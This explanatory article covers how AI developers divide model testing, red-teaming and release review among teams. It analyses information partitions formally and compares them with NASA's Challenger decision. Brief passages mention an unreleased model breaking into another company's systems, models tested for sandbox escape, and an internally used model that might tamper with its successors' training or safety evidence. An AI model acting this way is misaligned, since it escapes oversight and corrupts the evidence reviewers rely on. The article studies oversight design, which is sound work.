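# Information partitions and internal review inside AI developers

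## Who tests a model, who reviews the tests and who decides on release

An information partition describes which situations each person or team can tell apart and which they can't. In an organisation, it amounts to the pattern of who knows what. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have such partitions because they split up the work of checking a model. One team measures what the model can do. Other people look for ways it could be misused, and others protect the computers it runs on. Executives then decide whether to release the model to the public or to the company's own staff. They have usually done none of the testing and depend on what others tell them.

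Much of this arrangement is set out in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. A framework shows who is supposed to see which document, but it is weaker evidence of what people do in the week before a launch.

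### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The third stage is external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This section mainly follows OpenAI's Astra, because the company described that model's progress in some detail in the summer of 2026, and uses examples from other models to fill a few gaps.

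The people who train a model produce a series of snapshots of it, and they are the first to see how it behaves. Much of late training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs automated monitors over this activity and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Several groups therefore learn of the most serious events at the same time. Whatever the monitors do not flag presumably stays with the people running the training job.

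Capability evaluators test what a model can do, including dangerous things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they run automated tests with warning scores set in advance, and they can add "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might be able to do the same. Customers get a version that does refuse, so an evaluator may know much more about the model's raw ability than about the finished product. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

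Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that evaluators could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, partly because of this result and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. One group's preliminary finding had therefore changed the working conditions of several others weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September, after more tests, that the model met the Critical threshold.

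A red team consists of people or programs that look for ways a model or system can fail or be misused. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They had several months' access to snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to the company's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each finding applies to the snapshot tested, so a weakness found in an early one may be gone by launch, and later training may introduce another that nobody has looked for.

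Programs now do part of this work. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then compared the results with what outsiders had found in bug bounties (paid public searches for weaknesses) between April and September 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists Anthropic's goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders as met. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training sandboxes. Both exercises are called red-teaming, but the results of attacks on filters don't show whether a model can escape a sandbox.

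Safeguard staff write up the protections. OpenAI's Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well these work, and how much risk remains. Security staff control access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere) and watch the logs for intruders. The Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report go to a reviewing body, but some of the security evidence, the regular assessments of whether the controls work, goes to the company's leadership. The reviewers may look at any other relevant material if they know it exists.

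### The reviewing bodies at the three companies

OpenAI's reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, ask for more tests, and recommend either deploying the model or strengthening safeguards first. It cannot block a decision, because the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles the group's own decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

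These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In its November account of its stage-by-stage reviews, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework every Capabilities Report goes to the group. This could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that, with a review at every stage, some no longer reach the group.

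Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic organises its review around a Risk Report, which covers many models and is published every three to six months. The report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger the models pose. Internal experts draft it and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then use the report and the criticism to decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and deployment should proceed. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis of it without waiting for the next report.

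Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it, though they receive the internal criticism along with the report. Their approval is required only when a major role is played by a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that Anthropic's models look less dangerous given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The Trust has much more control over who governs the company than over any single release. Its members hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the economist Ben Bernanke joined, and it can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. It elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, but it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

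Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For models at the most serious capability levels, it also considers a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and names no body, which is why the commentator frontierrisk calls it thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. However, Google (2026) says in an update on its responsibility work that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that applications built on the models go through their own launch reviews. It is unclear from these documents who sits on the forum or who can overrule it.

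### Use inside the company before release

Employees use new models before the public does, often under lighter rules. This matters because some dangers are greatest inside the company. Anthropic points out that a model widely used within an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence on their safety.

Google DeepMind reviews safeguards against misuse only for external deployments. It requires a review of internal deployments that it considers high-risk when the concern is that the model could speed up AI research or escape human control. OpenAI applies its 2025 framework to every frontier model it plans to release, but to internal systems mainly when they are agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and push capabilities well beyond what existed before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian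 and European law, covers internal deployments only "in some cases". OpenAI has tightened its practice since the Hugging Face incident. It now requires a safety review before employees use a model, and it monitors all internal deployments that involve tools.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if its risks in automated research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. Williams and Freund call the coverage of internal models "a meaningful step forward". Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the risk is higher, so staff may start working with the model before the analysis appears. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin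 that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### Internal review, internal audit and external review

Internal review is the examination of safety evidence by employees who did not produce it, before or after a decision. The Safety Advisory Group's reading of a Capabilities Report meets this definition if the group's members did not run the tests. Anthropic's 2024 check of its first year under its own policy is harder to classify. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It is unclear from the log whether the people who made that judgement had also run the tests,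 which would make the check self-assessment rather than internal review.

Internal audit is a standing function that checks whether an organisation's controls work and reports to the board instead of management. The governance sections of the three companies' frameworks do not set up such a function for safety. The Safety Advisory Group does not qualify because it advises the executives who appoint it. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it implements its policy but does not specify that the reviewers report to the board.

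In external review, people whom a company does not employ examine its evidence. External testers instead work on the model itself and produce new evidence, as GPT-4o's outside red teamers did and as the government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI said it would ask to evaluate Astra would do. They need not see what the company's own staff found. Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. It must also get an outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning if the report covers a model that crosses a very high threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, it must also do so whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Williams and Freund wrote in March, before the Trust had that power, that the conditions for outside review were so narrow that Anthropic would in practice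 "be grading its own homework".

### Three ways a review can fail

Suppose a company reviews and releases a model that then does serious harm. The review could have gone in three quite different ways, each of which calls for a different fix.

**Nobody had the fact.** The tests may have missed a dangerous ability that no other team's records pointed to. The teams' pooled evidence would not have revealed it, so better tests might have helped but more meetings between teams would not. Missing an ability is an ordinary risk of testing, which is why OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

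**The reviewer lacked a fact that someone else in the company had.** A security engineer might have logs of a model getting around a network restriction during training, while the reviewing body reads a report on tests in which nothing of the kind happened. The company knew in a loose sense, but the people whose job was to weigh the danger did not. The same failure occurs when two teams each hold half of a fact, neither half is alarming by itself, and no one puts the halves together. This is the only case in which an information partition causes the failure.

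**The decision-maker had the information and proceeded.** OpenAI's chief executive can read a recommendation against release and release the model anyway. Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still release the model on marginal-risk grounds, with the approval of its board and Trust. Such a decision may be right, and it counts as a failure only if the judgement was poor given the evidence. In that case, the remedy involves authority and incentives, because everyone who needed the information already had it.

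Classifying a real case means asking first whether the pooled evidence would have revealed the fact, and then how far up the company the fact was reported. If the reviewers learned it but the executive did not, there is still a partition, one level higher. Answering these questions requires records of who received which document and when, which companies seldom publish. Executives' own accounts are a poor substitute because "nobody told me" is easier to defend than "I knew", and both can be partly true if an executive arranged not to be told.

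## What divided reviewers can know: a formal account

The claim that a company's pooled evidence would have revealed a danger depends on what it means for a team to know something, and for several teams to know it between them. Economists and computer scientists have had a formal account of this for decades. It leaves out most of what happens in a real office, including politics and fatigue, but it shows exactly what teams lose when knowledge is divided among them.

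### States, cells and knowledge

The game theorist Robert Aumann set out the model in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It starts with a list of states, each a complete description of how things might be. Exactly one state is true. A person's information divides the list into groups called cells, which together form her partition, and she learns only which cell contains the true state. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the model is dangerous. She knows that an event has occurred if it includes every state in that cell. In symbols, if ω is the true state and Π(ω) is the cell containing it, she knows event E when Π(ω) ⊆ E.

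Suppose a model is dangerous only if it can both write working attacks on software and escape its sandbox. Team A tests for attacks and team B tests for escapes.

| State | Writes attacks | Escapes | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Team A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and team B's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If the true state is 4, team A sees {3, 4} and can't rule out state 3, while team B sees {2, 4} and can't rule out state 2. Both of those states are harmless, so neither team knows that the model is dangerous, even though neither has made a mistake or hidden anything. Anyone who saw both teams' results would know, because only state 4 lies in both cells.

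The model assumes that everyone knows how everyone else's information is divided. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because the description of a state can include who learned what. If a reviewer is unsure whether team B ran its test, for example, we can split each state into one where the team ran it and one where it didn't. People who don't know that they don't know something are a harder problem, because, as Samet showed, their information does not form a partition. A reviewing body that has never heard of a certain set of security logs is in roughly this position. It doesn't wonder what the logs contain, so it won't ask for them. A partition model would overstate what this reviewer knows about its own ignorance.

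### Pooled knowledge and common knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the fact. "Pooled" knowledge here means distributed knowledge. In state 4, the two teams have pooled knowledge of the danger, although no individual knows of it.

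Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than pooled knowledge, which one finds by keeping only the states that lie in everybody's cell. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To find what is common knowledge, one starts from the true state, adds every state that either team would confuse with it, and repeats this for each added state until there is nothing left to add. If the true state is 4, team A would confuse it with state 3 and team B with state 2. Team B would also confuse state 3 with state 1, so the search covers the whole list, and only facts that hold in every state are common knowledge.

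This matters even for facts that both teams know. In state 4 both know that at least one test has found something. But team A thinks the true state may be 3, in which case team B would have found nothing and would think that perhaps nobody had. So team A doesn't know that team B knows this. If each team objects to a launch only when it is sure of the other's support, both may keep quiet.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the effect of a public statement with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. If two or more are, every child already knew this. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, and the muddy children eventually work it out from the others' failure to answer. They could not have done so without the announcement, even if he had told each child privately.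 Similarly, a statement at a meeting can let reviewers draw conclusions that they couldn't draw from separate memos with identical wording.

A release decision usually requires only that the person deciding learn of the danger. Halpern and Moses call the step from pooled knowledge to one person's knowledge "fact discovery", and the step to common knowledge "fact publication". Internal review mostly involves fact discovery. Fact publication becomes important when several people must act together, but it is hard to achieve in the strict sense because everyone would have to acquire the knowledge at the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a new definition to avoid this difficulty.

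### Three warnings and one release decision

Test results rarely settle a question outright, so a more realistic example needs probabilities. Suppose 10% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and the company blocks a release if the probability of danger is 50% or more. (That threshold makes sense if a harmful release and a needless block are equally bad. A company worried about catastrophes would choose a much lower one, but the reasoning would be the same.) Three teams each run their own test, which produces a warning with probability 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe.

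A warning is therefore three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Before any tests, the odds of danger are 1 to 9. One warning triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Suppose the warnings are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is dangerous, one team's result doesn't help predict another's. Then each further warning triples the odds again, so two warnings bring the probability to 50% and three bring it to 75%. A test without a warning halves the odds, so a team that sees only that result puts the probability of danger at about 5%.

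Now suppose that all three teams see a warning, and the company asks each whether its evidence puts the model above or below the threshold. Each team puts the probability of danger at 25% and truthfully reports "below threshold". Since each would have reported the same without a warning, at 5%, the decider learns nothing from the three reports and stays at 10%. Together, the three warnings make danger 75% likely, but the company releases the model. A decider who misreads "below threshold" as "found nothing" does even worse, ending up at about 1%.

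The following table shows what would happen across 10,000 such models, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| Warnings | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4,608 | 1% |
| 1 | 288 | 3,456 | 8% |
| 2 | 432 | 864 | 33% |
| 3 | 216 | 72 | 75% |

Two warnings come to 33% in the table instead of 50% because the third team's lack of a warning also counts as evidence. With verdicts alone, the company releases all 1,000 dangerous models. With the warnings themselves, it blocks the 288 models in the bottom row, of which 216 are dangerous and 72 are safe. Its wrong decisions fall from 1,000 to 856. The gain is real but modest because the company still releases 784 dangerous models, which the tests were too weak to catch even without the partition.

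In this example, the company mistakenly applied a threshold meant for all the evidence to each third separately. If it instead asked each team whether its probability was above 20%, a yes or no would reveal whether there had been a warning, and the reports would be just as short.

### Warnings with a shared cause

The figure of 75% depends heavily on independence. If all three teams relied on one test run, perhaps without realising it, their three warnings count as only one, and the probability is 25%. If there is a 50% chance that the three results are copies of a single result, and they are otherwise independent, the probability is about 30%. It drops below the 50% threshold once the chance of copying exceeds about 11%. Copying has such a large effect because three independent false alarms are much rarer (8 in 1,000 safe models) than a single false alarm that reaches all three teams (200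 in 1,000).

A team's accuracy does not determine how much it adds to what others have found. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with two noisy measurements of the same quantity, the second noisier than the first. The second is worthless to anyone who has the first if it contains all the noise of the first plus some of its own, but it helps if its noise is separate, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. So a company can give one team a better test and end up knowing less overall, for instance if the team replaces its own mediocre test with an excellent one that a neighbouring team already runs.

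A reviewer who hears of three warnings needs to know which model snapshot, test questions and software each one came from. A verdict or probability alone does not include this information.

### Exchanging conclusions and exchanging evidence

Aumann's main theorem makes it look promising that the teams might reach agreement by reporting exact probabilities and continuing to talk. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence differs. To prove this, take the set of states that the search for common knowledge produces. This set consists of whole cells of the first person's partition, and she must assign the event the same probability in each cell, since otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. Her probability therefore equals the event's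 probability given the whole set, calculated from the shared starting probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the second person, so their probabilities are equal.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people take turns stating their probabilities, each revising in light of what the other has just said, they reach agreement in a finite number of steps. Even a repeated figure can be informative. In one of Liang's examples, there are nine equally likely states, and Bob and Carly want to know whether the true one is 3 or 4. Bob knows the state is in {1, 2, 3} and says 1/3. Carly knows it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} and says 1/2. Neither learns anything from this, but then Bob says 1/3 again. If his cell had been {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from Carly's answer that the state was 4, and he would have said 1. Carly can therefore rule out state 4,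 and she revises her probability to 1/3.

But the agreed figure may differ from the one the pooled evidence supports. Suppose team A knows which of two versions of a model it tested and team B knows which version the company will ship, with all four combinations equally likely. The danger is that the company will ship the version that team A didn't test. Each team puts the probability of this at 50%, whichever version it knows about. They agree from the start, and telling each other their estimates would never change them. If either team named its version, the other would know whether the two versions differ.

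Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, exchanging probabilities leads in one step to the same result as exchanging the evidence, because exact ties are unusual. If the newer version had a 52% chance of shipping, team A would report 52% after testing the old version and 48% after testing the new one, so its figure would reveal which one it had tested. But the result requires exact figures and listeners who can work backwards from them. A report of "about even" would hide which version the team had tested, and "below threshold" is even less precise.

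A probability may also not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's illustration, two people toss a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one head in one toss expects heads next time with probability 2/3, as does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. The second person's figure deserves more weight, even though the two are identical. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example where probabilities don't show whether two people have the same evidence. Each person sees one of two flips of a biased coin, neither knows which flip the other saw, and both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one announces this, the other moves to about 94%. The right answer is still 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones. The 94% is a compromise between these two possibilities, which they could have told apart by comparing notes.

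People can also agree before they have finished learning from each other. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a conversation in which two perfectly rational people say 1/4 four times in a row and then settle on 3/4. Few people in a launch meeting could follow the reasoning that leads to 3/4 (the next section looks at how real groups perform), and most would stop after the second 1/4. Showing each other the test results is easier than relying on such an exchange.

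Aumann was cautious about applying his theorem to people. He pointed out that some people respect each other's opinions and "nevertheless disagree heartily", perhaps because they suspect each other of systematic bias. A safety team and a product team might also have different prior probabilities. The theorem wouldn't apply then, and they may still disagree after sharing all their information.

### When more information helps

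The statistician David Blackwell asked in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. His answer uses what later writers call a garbling, which is a source that one could produce from another by adding noise or discarding detail, without making new observations. For example, the verdict "below threshold" is a garbling of a test result, since anyone who has the result can work out the verdict. A rational decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the garbling, whatever she believes beforehand and whatever she stands to lose. Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every such decision-maker, the other is a garbling of it. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this converse only for cases with two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending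 it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes the limit on outcomes.

The philosopher I. J. Good published a closely related result in 1967: a rational person who can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. She can pick the best option for each possible finding, which she expects to do at least as well as picking one option for all of them, and better if some finding would change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the result to Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

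Evidence that never changes the choice has no value for that decision. A single team's test moves the probability to 25% or 5%, and the company releases the model either way. Two tests can raise it to at most 50%, where blocking and releasing are equally good, so one or two tests alone have no value. All three teams' tests together prevent 144 wrong decisions in 10,000. A manager who reviewed each team's budget separately could therefore cut all three, one at a time, for seemingly sound reasons.

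Good's proof assumes that the cost of looking is negligible. Inside a company, looking mainly takes attention, and a chief executive can't read every log. Wheeler describes the standard view that apparent exceptions to the principle just involve a hidden cost of this kind, which has to be weighed against the benefit. In the three-team example, examining the warnings is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.4% of what a wrong decision costs. That supports keeping reports short, but not leaving out the one detail the decision depends on. The 20% question showed that even a very short report can include that detail.

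The decider must also be free to choose the best action after each finding. Companies often follow fixed rules instead, and *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data can make the results of a fixed rule worse. Suppose a company blocks a model whenever any team reports a warning. It makes 2,200 wrong decisions in 10,000 with one team and 4,456 with three. Nearly all of the 4,456 are needless blocks, because more tests produce more false alarms. Three teams would still be better if releasing a dangerous model were more than about eight times as bad as blocking a safe one. A company that adds tests should therefore reconsider its rule for combining their results.

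Another assumption is that learning something changes nothing else. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would rather not find out first who the villain is. For an AI company, the obvious worry is leaks. If a report contains a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, each additional reader makes it a little likelier that an attacker will obtain the method, so reading the report makes the model more dangerous to release. This is one argument for need-to-know rules, which give people only the information their task seems to require. The argument applies much more to the details of the method than to the fact that it exists.

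Finally, the theorems treat evidence as if it came from an instrument, but in a company much of it comes from colleagues who care about the outcome. A lone decider can always ignore information she doesn't want, but when several people respond to each other, more information can hurt some or even all of them, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that someone who relies on another person's messages can end up worse off for having investigated beforehand. A team that wants a launch might run fewer tests or keep thinner notes once it learns that reviewers will read everything. Giving reviewers only the team's verdicts would not solve this, since the team could shade those too, and reviewers would find them harder to check. But access to existing records is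 less useful if only the interested team decides which tests to run and what to write down.

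## Facts that nobody hides and nobody puts together

In the formal model, teams can answer honestly and still leave a decision-maker unaware of what they collectively know. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Earlier flights had also damaged O-rings, and people throughout the agency knew it.

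### What structural secrecy means

Vaughan's *System Effects* uses the term structural secrecy for the way NASA's structure and its "information dependence" hid the seriousness of known damage from the people who were supposed to oversee safety. Information dependence means that these overseers got their data and analysis from the people they were overseeing. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan adds that structure affects how people interpret information as well as whether it reaches them. An organisation could therefore suffer from structural secrecy even if every employee could open every file.

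In structural secrecy, an engineer files a photograph of a burnt seal with an analysis concluding that the damage is tolerable, and his manager reads only the conclusion. If he hid the photograph, that would be concealment. If he wanted to show it to her but expected to be punished, he would be afraid to speak. If she asked not to see such photographs so that she could later deny having known, she would be wilfully ignorant. Penalties for hiding evidence and protection for whistleblowers don't help with structural secrecy, because the engineer thinks he has reported everything.

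In practice, structural secrecy is not always clearly separate from fear. Vaughan also uses the term for the silence of people who had relevant information but did not feel entitled to speak because of their rank or location. The term becomes less useful if it covers every silence in a hierarchy.

### How doubt disappears on the way up

NASA held a four-level review before each launch, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Contractors certified their hardware in writing at Level IV. NASA managers reviewed it at the other three levels: project managers at centres such as the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama (Level III), the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II), and the associate administrator for space flight (Level I). Participants were supposed to challenge each other's reasoning.

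The lowest-level shuttle reviews lasted whole days and covered thick packages of charts. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) reports that by the top review, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped. Each cut may have been sensible, since senior officials had an entire shuttle to consider. But each was also a garbling in Blackwell's sense, and the officials at the top could not reconstruct what the lower levels had left out.

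Formal categories had a similar effect. A 1981 NASA document stated that the shuttle would carry some risk even after engineers had done everything they could, and that they must decide before each flight whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Charts for parts all over the vehicle therefore carried the words "acceptable risk". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw the words on the booster charts and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Insiders took them to mean that engineers had followed the procedure. Such a label records that someone settled the question, but not how close the decision was.

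In July 1985, after a flight on which a backup O-ring had eroded, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. Commissioners thought he had ignored it, but Vaughan found that he had followed the rules, because a waiver at NASA was a signed document allowing an exception after an extra review. However, he issued the waivers at Level III, and the commission found that the Level I and Level II officials responsible for *Challenger*, who might have reopened the matter, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

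Specialised language also made warnings easier to miss. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster motors, wrote in a 1985 memo that there could be a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joint. NASA used this alarming word as an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. People who wanted to convey real worry spoke of "a bad day". Vaughan infers that Boisjoly was only stating the known category. Her evidence is stronger on how his readers would have understood the word than on what he meant by it.

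Finally, reviewers relied on other people's approval. Senior officials and specialists from other projects depended on the booster group's engineering. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Many people approved each flight, but their approvals rested largely on one analysis. The readiness paperwork for *Challenger* was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

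### How damage became normal

Vaughan calls the longer process the normalisation of deviance. A group accepts a departure from expected performance, and that becomes the precedent for accepting a larger one. The shuttle's design did not permit any O-ring erosion. When some appeared on the second flight, engineers treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and calculated that the seal could tolerate more. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The engineers repeated this sequence for years, accepting more and more damage.

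The pattern of evidence made the danger in the space shuttle's O-ring joints easier to miss. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) distinguishes between mixed, weak and routine signals. Signals were mixed when several clean flights followed a damaged one. A weak signal came in January 1985, when a launch after three nights of around 20°F (-7°C) produced the worst damage so far. Engineers suspected the cold but thought such a cold spell unlikely to recur in Florida. By the middle of that year, erosion was occurring on every flight and had become routine. A new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, so the engineers took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint. They also believed that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed.

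Safe landings were much weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. A vehicle with a 4% chance of destruction on every flight would survive 24 flights more than a third of the time.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the next morning would be far colder than any previous launch. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly and arranged a teleconference for that evening. To be ready in time, they divided up the charts, and some people wrote the recommendation without seeing the data. This created a small information partition inside the team that was raising the alarm. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. But their charts also included tests suggesting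 that the seals would work at 30°F and evidence of a leak at 75°F.

The call connected 34 people at three sites. Mulloy challenged the argument, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior manager then told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When they announced this on the call, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked for comments, and no one spoke.

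| People | What they knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The case against launching, and that their managers had overruled it | That people at the other sites had expected a cancellation |
| Thiokol's managers | The engineers' case and their continued opposition | The same |
| Marshall's managers on the call | The original advice, the reasons for it and the reversal | That the engineers in Utah still objected |
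| Marshall's director | That some people at Thiokol had raised a concern, reportedly resolved | How strongly the engineers opposed the launch |
| Level I and II officials | The weather forecast and the ice on the launch pad | The engineers' objection, and the original advice not to launch |

During the break, the leading Marshall decision-maker was making a list of people to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah couldn't hear this and didn't know they had support. After the break they stayed silent, and the other sites wrongly took this as agreement. This is the problem from the formal account, where each party would act if it knew the other supported it. Neither NASA nor Thiokol ever brought all the participants together to compare their recollections, and many first learned what had happened at the other sites when they read Vaughan's manuscript.

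At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He later testified that the seals were a Level III issue that had been resolved. Reinartz testified that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule. She picked the three most controversial apparent violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had recommended earlier flights with damaged seals. She also found that 15 working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who opposed launching.

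She thinks structural secrecy affected the commission too. It had three months, so its staff conducted 160 interviews and briefed the commissioners on what seemed important, losing context in the process. She concluded that the launch was a mistake and that such mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced" (from her 1996 book, quoted in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

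One of her weaker arguments is that NASA's managers could have waited to launch until that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, if they had thought the morning unsafe. Those temperatures were still below Thiokol's limit, so the managers' failure to wait shows little about what they believed.

The main opposing view is that the managers had the information and judged it badly. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns, but denied that poor communication was the underlying problem. NASA staff had presented the joint's flaws to all levels of shuttle management, including in at least one detailed briefing at headquarters, and nobody proposed grounding the fleet. The committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people and found that both organisations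 had put schedule and cost ahead of safety. It also thought Reinartz might have broken the review rules by not reporting the teleconference, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's finding that managers followed every launch rule.

Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's account from the other direction. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had testified that he had his say and that managers then made their decision, which he considered their right, so by his account there was no failure to communicate in that room.

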